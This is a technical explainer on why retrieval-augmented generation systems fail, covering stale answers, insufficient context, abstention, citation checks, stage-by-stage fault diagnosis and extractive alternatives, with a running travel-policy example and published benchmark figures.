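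This comparison doesn't show that shallow processing causes errors. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and well-connected graphs, and the search may have missed the evidence needed for some of the questions answered wrongly. A second experiment, with 667 questions, addressed the problem of missing evidence by putting both supporting and distracting passages in every prompt. When the model answered correctly, its early layers linked the question's words more strongly to each other, whereas wrong answers came with stronger links between the question and answer words taken from the passages. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model tends to fail when it matches the wording of a passage before it has properly processed the question.

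In one experiment, researchers changed a model's attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others. In the early layers, they strengthened the links within the question by half and halved the strength of the links to the passages. In the later layers, they strengthened the links between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, or about 34 more correct answers. This suggests that the model's original attention pattern contributes to some errors, although the researchers designed the changes using the same 667 questions they tested them on. A company can't make such changes to a commercial model whose weights are secret.

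A passage can also mislead a model by giving part of the answer. *CLADE* (2026) edited pages to name only the broader category an answer belongs to, such as "bacterial pneumonia" without the specific type. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8 per cent of the questions when the page didn't mention the answer at all, but only 55.3 per cent when the page named the category. Across three models of similar size, 84 to 95 per cent of answers were correct when the page gave the full answer, but only 45 to 59 per cent when it gave the category. A model might guess in the same way if a travel policy put Oslo in "price band B" without listing the amounts.

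### Logic, units and exceptions

LIT-RAGBench, the test by Itai and colleagues that included tables with merged cells, also measures whether models draw the right conclusion from ordinary text. Its 114 questions, in Japanese and in English translation, are about invented companies and products. For questions that have an answer, the prompt contains the evidence and related but irrelevant documents in random order. Of the 15 models tested, mostly from 2025, GPT-5 had the highest overall score, with 87.2 per cent in both languages.

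Some questions require the model to apply a rule to a case the text doesn't name, such as whether a ban on electronic devices covers wireless earphones. Itai and colleagues call this category logic. Most commercial models did well on it, but units caused errors. When a question asked for a capacity in gigabytes, models copied "500 MB" from the document instead of answering 0.5 GB. The grading counted this as wrong, although a person might accept it. A more serious error occurred in Japanese, where models often wrote 760 million yen instead of 7.6 billion. Itai and colleagues recommend stating the required unit in the prompt.

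Models also missed exceptions. One question was about the prices of three companies' meeting rooms, and one company's price list had extra notes that changed the amount. The model gave the basic fee for all three. A model could miss the sentence about trade fairs in the same way if the employee asked about several cities at once.

### When the old answer survives

Retrieved text may conflict with what a model learned in training because a fact has since changed. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested how models handle this conflict in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts about drug labels, company results, athletes' clubs, deaths, company officers and chemical classifications. All of these facts had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported.

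When asked in August whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's own site, but Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on 1 March.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues saved one list of ten search results for each of 223 facts. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). They made sure every list included a page with the right answer. Luna and six configurations of open-weight models received the same lists and could open the pages. The six were GLM-5.3-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, qwen3-8b, and gemma-4-31b with and without reasoning.

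Search helped every model. It raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points on claim checks, where the model judges whether a statement such as "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid" is accurate. On open questions, 85.8 to 95.4 per cent of the models' answers were correct with search. Both ranges exclude questions that a model declined to answer.

How often models answered from search snippets alone, without opening a page, ranged from 2.6 per cent of searches for gpt-oss-120b to 76 per cent for qwen3-8b. Luna did so in 9.9 per cent of cases with the saved lists but in 53.6 per cent with OpenAI's own web search, so the search tool seems to matter as well as the model.

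| | Snippets only | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Citation contradicts the answer | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Opening the page explains only part of this difference. The snippets column comes largely from qwen3-8b and the two gemma configurations, which relied on snippets far more than the others, and qwen3-8b was also the least accurate model on open questions. The difference also depends on the subject. For the athletes, 72 per cent of the result lists had the current club in a snippet and 70 per cent had the old one, so a model that read only snippets often found both. On the athlete questions, the open-weight models gave an outdated answer 20.2 per cent of the time from snippets alone and 2.1 per cent when they cited a page they had opened.

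A separate test gives stronger evidence, because it changed only how the model received the page. Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and counted how often each model accepted them:

| | Model has to find the page | Page already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

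Putting the correct page in the prompt removed nearly all the errors of the two larger models but only half of those of qwen3-8b, the smallest. Even the correct page made qwen3-8b accept more false claims than it did with no evidence, when it accepted only one of the 50.

A basic RAG system resembles the right-hand column because it puts whole chunks into the prompt. An agent whose search tool returns short extracts resembles the left-hand column. Its designer could require the agent to open at least one page before answering, or have the tool return full chunks.

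The position of the question may also matter. An agent receives the question first and then adds each page it opens below it. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed checks in which a model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, restating the question after every page the model opened. The models got 41 right. They might have got some of those right on any second attempt, but restating the question adds few tokens.

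### What happens inside the model

Walters and colleagues also examined why a model can give an outdated answer even when the right page is in its prompt. They tested three of the open-weight models on athletes' transfers. The first version of each prompt gave a short list of facts, including the player's old club, then asked for the current one. The second version added the player's current Wikipedia page.

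The logit lens shows which words a model favours partway through its processing. A model normally turns only its last layer's numbers into scores for the next word. The lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Walters and colleagues used it, and a related method called the Jacobian lens, to follow the scores of the old and new clubs from layer to layer.

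When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club moved ahead in the upper layers and stayed there. When it failed, the new club led at first, but the old club overtook it in the last layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club rose first and stayed ahead. Adding the page raised the new club's score even in the failures. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club's score rose by an average of 3.4 points and the old club's fell by 2.4, compared with a rise of 9.5 and a fall of 7.4 in its successes. The page therefore influenced the model in the failures, but too weakly to displace the old answer.

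The evidence for this account is limited. It covers only transfers, and gemma-4-31b failed just nine times. The lenses track only the first part of a club's name, and at the second-to-last layer the higher-scoring club matched the model's answer about 85 per cent of the time. Nobody altered the scores to test whether they cause the answer. The prompt also stated the old club, much as an employee might ask, "The limit for Oslo is still 180 euros, isn't it?" The experiment therefore tests a conflict between two texts as well as one between memory and a text.

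These failures seem to be the opposite of those that Guo and colleagues found, in which the model relied too much on retrieved text. Both can occur because the prompts differed. Guo and colleagues' prompts contained distracting passages, while the others placed a false statement before the right page. Telling the model to trust the passages more might help it use the right page, but it might also make distracting passages more likely to mislead it.

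### Testing whether the text is sufficient

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, either the prompt lacked the evidence or the model misused it. Joren and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking whether the retrieved text is sufficient. They call it sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from the information in it.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient text with a question about which famous laboratory contained the room that supposedly gave the web error "404 Page Not Found" its name. A text that explains the error and lists its possible causes is highly relevant but insufficient because it doesn't identify the laboratory, while one that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

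Judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a program can do it while the system is running. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements in 93 per cent of 115 cases. But sufficient text can still be wrong. An expired policy that gives a limit for Oslo counts as sufficient, so this check can't replace a date filter.

Joren and colleagues then compared the answers of several 2024 models on the same 115 questions:

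| | Sufficient text: correct | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

The models gave some wrong answers even when the text was sufficient, so better search alone would not have removed all the errors. When the text was insufficient, they declined to answer only 50 to 62 per cent of the questions and answered the rest correctly, from memory or by luck. Each half of the table covers only 50 to 65 questions, so small differences between the models mean little.

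The best-known finding is that retrieval makes models less willing to decline questions. In one collection of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them when given no documents and 18.6 per cent when given documents. Much of that drop is desirable, because the documents contained enough information to answer 77 per cent of the questions. Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of questions when given no documents and to 66.1 per cent when given insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient documents, which may be harder, so retrieval probably didn't cause the whole increase.

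### How current models behave

Newer models still answer many questions whose answers aren't in the text they are given, but the share varies greatly from test to test. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used an established collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Claude and Gemini models answered 8.5 to 11.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 28.9 to 51.1 per cent.

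*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that doctors had written without seeing the report, so a quarter of them happened to have no answer in it. The models answered between 11.7 and 26.0 per cent of these anyway. Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2 per cent and wrongly declined 5.7 per cent of the answerable questions. Overall scores can hide differences in how often models answer unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.717 and 0.710 overall, but Maverick answered almost twice as many unanswerable questions.

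A model can also decline too many questions. In LIT-RAGBench, Claude Sonnet 4 was best at recognising unanswerable questions, identifying 95 per cent of them in Japanese and 97 per cent in English, but it also declined 15 per cent of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37 per cent in English. GPT-5 recognised nearly as many unanswerable questions, 90 per cent in Japanese and 93 per cent in English, and declined only 4 and 9 per cent of the answerable ones. Only three questions tested contradictory documents, which is too few to compare the models on this.

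A model can also wrongly conclude that something doesn't exist because the documents don't mention it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about features of the game Minecraft, using a copy of its wiki from March 2025. The answers to 300 of the questions appeared only in later pages. When one of these questions asked how well copper horse armour protects a horse, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would give 0 points of protection. The game added the armour after the copy was made. A travel assistant makes the same mistake if it tells an employee that the company has no hotel limit for Tromsø when the search has merely failed to find one.

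In DeclineCraft, models correctly declined to answer significantly more often with five retrieved chunks than without documents in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This differs from Joren and colleagues' result partly because DeclineCraft counts only unanswerable questions, while their overall figures include questions that the documents made answerable. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at declining.

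### Fewer and better passages

The DeclineCraft results support short prompts. On average, models correctly declined to answer less often when given ten chunks instead of five. But adding both query rewriting and reranking to hybrid search also reduced how often each of the 12 models tested correctly declined. A better search finds text closer to the question, which probably makes an answer seem available when it isn't.

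Reranking can therefore improve answers when the evidence exists and make errors more likely when it doesn't. A company that tests only questions with known answers will see only the improvement, so its test should also include some questions like the one about Tromsø.

Searching again involves the same trade-off. When models could judge their retrieved passages and request up to two more searches, they correctly declined to answer less often in 30 of the 40 combinations, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a separate step identifies the missing information and searches for it. Google reports that the product answered 90.1 per cent of a set of multi-step questions correctly. All of those questions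 have known answers, so the test doesn't show whether the system stops when there is nothing to find.

### Instructions and examples

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions and short reference texts that usually covered only one or two of the parts. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 per cent. Telling the models to use only the reference material, and to say so when it didn't cover a part, reduced these rates to 0 and 6 per cent respectively. With this instruction, Llama also withheld an answer for 7 per cent of the parts that the text did cover.

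This result comes from 30 short cases. The instruction works less well when the passages seem to contain an answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 per cent of the questions that had insufficient evidence. Many of these passages named the right people and places but left out the one fact needed to answer the question.

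No instruction can be expected to make a model catch every false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counted only declining to answer as correct. A small model can notice such a change only if it remembers the original fact or if another passage contradicts the altered one. If someone mistypes the Oslo limit as 159 euros in the policy, the model has no memory of the correct figure and no other passage to check it against.

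In Sinha and McDonald's test, adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt made 12 of 13 models decline more of the answerable questions. Across all the models, it removed a net 55 false answers, but it also removed 272 answers to answerable questions, about three quarters of which had largely matched the correct text. Another method kept a model's answer only if enough of the 12 other models had also answered. This lowered the rate of false answers by 4 points with no measurable loss in the overall score, but running 13 models for every question would be expensive.

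Training a model to say "I don't know" does not reliably teach it when to do so. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", but on one collection the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that one common method of training models to refuse made them refuse too many questions, while another method reduced the problem.

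### Checking the evidence before the model answers

A separate program can assess the passages before deciding whether to call the model. Chen and colleagues built one called RINSE, which combines three checks. The first tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, and the second tests whether any passage offers an answer. In the third, a small language model checks whether all the passages together are sufficient.

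Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a leading commercial model and 50 per cent for guessing. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds per question. But a working system has only one set of passages to score, so the designer still has to choose the minimum score that counts as sufficient.

A model that declined whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would also withhold correct answers, because the 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered correctly without sufficient text. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which increased the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10 per cent. An employer may prefer the stricter rule for questions about its travel policy, because a lucky guess about a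 hotel limit is of little use.

### Quotations and citations

Asking the model to quote its evidence before it answers can help it use the right text. Du, Tian and colleagues nearly doubled a small model's accuracy on long arithmetic prompts by having it copy out the relevant facts and answer from the copy. *GRACE* (2026) trains models to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and to extract the key passages.

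A model can quote a passage accurately even when the passage doesn't answer the question. Sinha and McDonald required every answer to be an exact extract from the report, and the models still answered up to a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Quotations are useful mainly because a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the source. That check would catch an invented sentence, but not a model that quotes the Oslo row correctly and then answers 180.

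Citations need to be checked separately, because a model can cite a page that contradicts its answer. On open questions that asked for sources, Walters and colleagues found that 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers (81.8 per cent) pointed to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of 694 attached to current answers. Some of this difference is expected, since a current page will contradict an outdated answer. Still, checking whether the cited page states the same value would have caught most of these wrong answers.

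It might not have caught the PayPal error, because a wrong answer can still match the source it cites. The cited article was out of date and probably did name Chriss as chief executive.

Overstatement is harder to detect than a wrong value. After Mohammadi added the instruction, most of the remaining errors made the source sound more definite than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score was 6.5. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers to the covered parts, it found such errors in 2 per cent of them, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17 per cent of the same answers.

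A general faithfulness score can also penalise a model for rightly saying that it lacks information. Mohammadi scored 20 answers with RAGAS, a tool that measures how many of an answer's statements the retrieved text supports. RAGAS marked down all 20, including five that Mohammadi had judged faultless, partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

A narrower check would work better for the hotel question. A program can look up the cited chunk, confirm that 195 appears in the Oslo row under 2026, and check that the policy is valid on the date of the trip. If any step fails, the program can show the employee the policy section without the model's answer.

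## Finding the stage that failed

When the system answers 180 euros instead of 195, any stage could have caused the error. Each stage's failure needs a different fix, and the answer alone doesn't show which stage failed.

### Five checks in order

A developer can trace a fault only if the system saves the search results with their ranks, the list after filtering and reranking, the exact prompt, and the answer. The developer can then look for the stage where the evidence disappeared.

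| Check | Where to look | What to repair if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence in the source? | The current policy file | The document itself |
| Is it in a chunk? | Every chunk of that document | Extraction, splitting or updating |
| Is it in the top k? | The results before and after filtering and reranking | The search, a filter or the reranker |
| Is it in the final prompt? | The exact text sent to the model | The program that builds the prompt |
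| Is the answer correct? | The model's reply | The model or its instructions |

Repairs should start at the first check that fails. If the search missed the hotel table, the prompt will lack it even when the program that builds the prompt works correctly.

Reliable Data Engineering's blog post *RAG Is Lying to You* (2026) uses a similar sequence. For the second check, it looks up the chunks by the document's identifier, because a failed search can't show whether a chunk exists. It also repeats the search without filters. If the right chunk then appears, its labels or the filter must be wrong.

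The second check can pass even though splitting caused the failure. *StrucChunk* (2026) gives the example of a question about detention under section 167(2)(a) of India's code of criminal procedure. Ordinary splitting had produced a chunk that began "(a) where he is accused" without the section number, and the search missed it. One way to confirm this cause is to add the missing heading to the chunk and search again.

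The rank of the missed evidence also helps in choosing a repair. With the splitting method that *StrucChunk* proposes, the search left the right section out of the top five for 98 of 501 questions. Nine of those sections were missing from the extracted text, about 27 ranked sixth to tenth, and about 62 ranked lower. Passing ten chunks to the model instead of five would therefore supply the evidence for at most about 27 of the 98.

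In daily use, nobody has marked the right answer in advance. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a program that looks for warning signs in the saved records, such as an answer given without any retrieved text or a refusal despite a relevant chunk. An early fault can trigger the warnings for later stages, so the program combines the signs from all stages before it names the stage that failed.

Failures are harder to diagnose in agents that search several times. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted errors at known steps of three-step searches by Claude Haiku 4.5 and let the agent continue. They then tested whether diagnostic methods could find the planted error in the runs that ended with a wrong answer. A method that checks how much of the evidence each step covered found 91 per cent of the errors planted in the first step and none of those in the second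 or third. But it attributed 96 per cent of all failures to the first step, so the 91 per cent is little evidence that it can locate errors. A language model acting as judge and a method based on repairing individual steps correctly located only 25 to 48 per cent of the errors planted in the later steps.

### Counting the losses for 100 questions

Suppose the company runs the checks on 100 test questions, all of which the source documents can answer.

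| | Questions remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the source | 100 | |
| Evidence in the index | 98 | 2 |
| Evidence in the top k | 80 | 18 |
| Evidence in the prompt | 78 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 66 | 12 |

Each loss is the difference from the row above, and the losses add up to the 34 failures. The last row should count a correct answer only if the evidence was in the prompt. If the model also guesses three of the 22 questions without evidence correctly, the system's overall score is 69, but generation has still lost 12.

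Search lost the most questions, but a perfect search wouldn't gain all 18, because later stages would lose some of them again. The program that builds the prompt keeps the evidence for 78 of 80 questions, and the model then answers 66 of 78 correctly. If these rates also hold for the recovered questions, perfecting one stage at a time gives:

```
Indexing:      100 × 80/98 × 78/80 × 66/78  =  67.3   (gain  1.3)
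Search:         98 × 78/80 × 66/78          =  80.9   (gain 14.9)
Packing:        80 × 66/78                  =  67.7   (gain  1.7)
Generation:     78                          =  78.0   (gain 12.0)
```

A perfect repair to search would gain the most, but only by about three questions. Real repairs are imperfect, and halving the losses would gain about seven questions for search and six for generation. If a clearer instruction in the prompt takes an hour and a new reranker takes a month, the company should try the instruction first. With only 100 questions, the difference between 18 losses and 12 could also easily be due to chance.

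### Supplying the evidence, and withholding it

In an oracle test, the tester puts the correct evidence into the prompt by hand. Search errors can't affect the result, so any remaining failure comes from the model, its instructions or the marking.

Suppose the company repeats the 78 questions whose evidence reached the prompt, this time supplying only that evidence, and the model answers 72 correctly instead of 66. Including the other passages had led to six more wrong answers, which is a reason to pass fewer or better chunks. The model got the remaining six wrong even without those passages, so they may need a stronger model or a clearer table. Running the same test on the other 22 questions would show how many the model could answer if the earlier stages delivered the evidence.

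Strict marking can make a model look worse than it is. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 answers that were marked wrong although the model, which had up to 7 billion weights, had been given a passage containing the answer. Most had no meaningful overlap with the passage. But 7 to 8 per cent were partly correct or wordy answers that failed only because they didn't match the expected text. Counting these as correct raised the largest model's score on one group of questions from 14.6 to about 21 per cent.

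In a no-retrieval test, the model answers the same questions without documents, which shows what it can answer from parametric memory or by guessing. *TASR-RAG* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the model gave exactly the expected answer 45.4 per cent of the time without documents, 51.6 per cent when it also reasoned step by step, and 53.4 per cent with ordinary RAG. The 53.4 per cent score is therefore a poor measure of search quality. Search contributed more on Natural Questions, where the corresponding scores were 19.9, 23.8 and 34.2 per cent.

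On questions about a private travel policy, the model should score close to zero without documents. If it doesn't, the questions may be too easy to guess. Comparing the runs with and without documents also shows which questions the model answered correctly only without them. In those cases, the retrieved text probably misled the model.

### Why published breakdowns disagree

In 2024, Scott Barnett and colleagues published *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, an early list of what can go wrong. Later studies have counted how often each stage fails, and their results differ widely.

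Studies disagree partly because they include different failures. Sun and colleagues found that 64.5 per cent of errors occurred after retrieval and reranking, but they examined only cases in which the search had found the evidence. Limiting the 100 questions above in the same way, to those with the evidence in the top k, would raise generation's share of failures from 35 per cent (12 of 34) to 86 per cent (12 of 14).

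Studies also draw the boundaries between stages differently. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), attributes 40.9 per cent of failures to retrieval, 28.2 per cent to assembling the prompt and 30.9 per cent to generation. The retrieval share includes 12.7 points for answers missing from the documents and 7.4 points for outdated documents. Counting these separately leaves 20.8 points for retrieval, well below generation. The categories come from a review of more than 150 papers, but the thesis doesn't explain alongside the figures how their frequencies were measured, so the decimals suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

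Even for the same errors, the result depends on who assigns the blame. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted 377 wrong answers by hand and with a program:

| Stage blamed | By people | By the program |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 | 83 |
| Retrieval | 161 | 127 |
| Reranking | 46 | 45 |
| Generation | 93 | 122 |

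The program and the people chose the same stage for only 57.8 per cent of the answers, although their totals look fairly similar. The people looked for the earliest stage that had gone wrong, while the program started from the last stage and attributed the failure to generation whenever enough of the evidence had reached the model.

Evaluators also choose how much of the evidence a search must find to count as successful. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing RAG systems, sets the threshold at 70 per cent or more, because models can often answer from part of the evidence. A search that finds three of the four facts a question needs would pass, but it would fail if the threshold were 100 per cent.

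Some errors could reasonably belong to either of two stages. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the question is why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The right chunk refers to the Philippines only as "the country", so the search ranked it too low. They count this as a chunking error, but someone who checks only whether the text survived splitting would count it as a search error.

A breakdown of errors by stage describes one system at one time. Leung and colleagues began with 832 wrong answers to 3,108 questions. They replaced fixed-length chunks with chunks that follow sentence boundaries, retrieved more of them and passed more to the model. The number of wrong answers fell to 534. According to their program, chunking errors fell from 239 to 88 and retrieval errors from 262 to 130, while generation errors rose slightly from 272 to 288. Generation's share of the failures therefore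 rose from 33 to 54 per cent, mainly because errors at other stages fell. Because they changed the splitting and the number of chunks together, the result doesn't show how much each change helped.

### When better retrieval gives worse answers

Improving one stage can also make the next one fail more often. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied how many chunks the search returned for 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs:

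| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer text in the prompt | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Muthyam suggests that the extra text may have distracted the model, or that some prompts were too long for it. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, and the program cut its input at 512 tokens. Prompts with five chunks averaged 470 tokens, so some probably exceeded the limit. The question came after the passages, so the cut may have removed it.

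Distraction also explains the individual results poorly. With 140-token chunks, accuracy rose from 26.0 per cent with four chunks to 45.4 per cent with five, and more distracting text shouldn't produce such a rise. The figures are a good reason to check the final prompt, but weak evidence about how current models handle a fifth chunk.

### The claim that chunking causes 80 per cent of failures

Many articles for developers say that 80 per cent of RAG failures come from chunking. Reliable Data Engineering attributes the figure to a 2025 study of policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Pal, in *The surprising reason your AI retrieval actually fails*, also cites a 2025 study of policy documents and adds that better chunking raised faithfulness from about 0.5 to about 0.8. Moklabs' *Enterprise RAG Failures & Data Quality* (2026), a report written by an AI agent,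 attributes 80 per cent of failures to chunking and document processing together and credits the figure to another website.

The closest published match is *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026), which tested question answering on CDC policy documents. It doesn't contain the 80 per cent figure or sort failures by cause. It reports comparing two ways of splitting the documents but gives no separate results for them.

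Maharjan and Yadav measured how well a small model, Mistral 7B, answered ten questions with three setups. They scored faithfulness, which is how well the documents support an answer, and report averages of 0.35 without retrieval, 0.62 with basic retrieval and 0.80 with a reranker. The last average is wrong and should be 0.70, based on their scores for the ten questions. The paper seems to have swapped it with the average relevance score for basic retrieval, which is 0.797. Reranking lowered faithfulness on three of the ten questions.

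No known study supports the 80 per cent claim. Leung and colleagues studied a system that used plain fixed-length chunks, and the people who sorted its errors attributed 20 per cent of them to chunking.

### Weak points in the measurements

All these counts depend on the test questions. It is convenient to have a language model write each question from a single chunk, but such questions make the search look better than it is because they reuse the chunk's words. Each question can also be answered fully from one chunk, so the test can't show that splitting has separated the hotel table from the sentence about trade fairs. If extraction has dropped the table, the model can't write a question about it.

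If the company uses questions from employees instead, someone has to mark the evidence for each, preferably in the original document, because a list of correct chunk numbers becomes invalid when the company changes its splitter. The questions should also cover different tasks in realistic proportions. In Singh's tests on Indian government rules, for example, BM25's top five results contained only 56 per cent of the evidence for table look-ups, so a test with few table look-ups would have made BM25 look better.

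Incomplete relevance labels cause another error. If the hotel limits also appear in a staff handbook but the test lists only the travel policy as correct, a search that returns the handbook counts as a failure. Checking for the answer's text instead can count a failed search as a success, because a short answer such as "195" may appear in unrelated chunks. In one of Muthyam's tests, the search found the marked paragraph for 59.2 per cent of questions, but 60.8 per cent of the prompts contained the answer text. At least eight prompts therefore contained the text without the marked paragraph. A person has to read these prompts to find out whether the labels are incomplete or the match is a coincidence.

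Language models often grade the answers, but their scores are unreliable for single cases. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same 80 answers for faithfulness. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.38 (Kendall's tau), so, ignoring ties, they agreed on which of two answers was more faithful for about 69 per cent of pairs. Their average scores differed by 0.08, but both ranked the systems in the same order. A model's scores may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems but not for deciding whether a single answer about Oslo is faulty.

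Judge models can also miss most errors. Guo tested RAGAS, the scoring tool that wrongly penalised admissions of missing information in Mohammadi's test. It scored 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful to their sources and, with a pass mark of 0.7, flagged only 36.8 per cent of them. Someone should therefore check a sample of the answers that a judge accepts as well as those it rejects.

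A single score can't locate a fault either. In another experiment with 500 questions, Guo replaced the best search result with a worse one, and the average RAGAS faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.71. When a weaker model answered from the original passages instead, the score fell to 0.74. An engineer who saw only the lower score couldn't tell which change had caused it. Guo also proves that locating faults in a pipeline requires at least as many independent measures as stages, because different combinations of faults can produce the same overall score.

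The documents can answer all 100 questions above, so the count doesn't measure how often the system invents a hotel limit for Tromsø. Unanswerable questions need a separate count, because for them the first check should fail and the system should decline to answer.

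## When the retrieved text is enough without a generated answer

If an employee asks for the 2026 hotel limit in Oslo and the search finds the hotel section of the travel policy, the system can show her the table. She can read the limit, 195 euros, without a generated answer. Skipping the generation step avoids all its errors, as well as its cost and delay, but leaves her some work that a model could have done.

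### Five results that need no generated text

A system can return any of these results for the Oslo question:

| Form | What the employee receives | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of documents | "Travel policy 2026", followed by other titles | Open the policy and find the table |
| Highlighted passage | The hotel section with the Oslo row marked | Read the row and its headings |
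| Copied span | "195", with a link to its place in the table | Check the row and the year |
| Stored answer | "195 euros per night", saved with an earlier question | Check that the saved question matches hers |
| Database value | 195, with the conditions of the query | Check the conditions |

Highlighting a passage takes little extra software, because the index only has to record where each chunk begins and ends in its document. To get a database value, the system runs a generated query, like the one that added up the hotel stays.

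Researchers call copying a span from a passage extractive question answering. In the classic design, a model reads the question and a passage together and gives every token two scores, one for being the start of the answer and one for being its end. The program then picks the span with the highest total:

```
score(i, j)  =  start_i + end_j        where i ≤ j
```

Suppose the passage is "In 2026, employees may spend 195 euros per night in Oslo." A well-trained model gives "195" the highest start score and "euros" the highest end score, so the program returns "195 euros". The program may pick the wrong words, but it can't return an amount that isn't in the passage. Many of these models also score the possibility that the passage has no answer, and the program returns nothing if that score is higher than every span's score. If the answer is in a table, the program should copy the row and column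 headings along with the cell, since "195" alone doesn't show what the number refers to.

A stored answer works like an entry in a list of frequently asked questions. The system compares the employee's question with the saved questions and returns the answer to the closest one. Two questions about the same thing usually resemble each other more than a question resembles a table. But a question about Oslo in 2025 is also nearly identical to one about Oslo in 2026, so the system should check that names and years match exactly.

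### Preparing answers in advance

Ordinary extraction runs a model over each retrieved passage after the question arrives. In 2019, Minjoon Seo and colleagues did most of this processing in advance. Their system, an early example of phrase retrieval, gave every phrase in the English Wikipedia its own searchable embedding and answered a question by finding the closest phrase. The index covered up to 60 billion phrases in less than two terabytes because the system built each phrase's embedding from one vector for its first token and one for its last. A passage of 100 tokens contains 1,810 phrases of up to 20 tokens but needs only 200 vectors, two per token. Seo and colleagues reported that the system was at least as accurate as earlier ones on a standard test and at least 58 times as fast on ordinary processors.

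In 2021, Patrick Lewis, who had led the work that named RAG, and his colleagues built PAQ ("probably asked questions"), a collection of question-answer pairs. They used programs to pick likely answers out of Wikipedia and write a question for each, and kept a pair only if a separate question-answering system gave the same answer. This left 65 million pairs. Answering questions by searching these pairs was about as accurate as using other systems of the time that retrieved and read passages, and one version could answer more than 1,000 questions per second. The search scores were also a good guide to which answers were likely to be wrong. When they sent only those questions to a larger model, the combined system was more accurate than the larger model alone and twice as fast.

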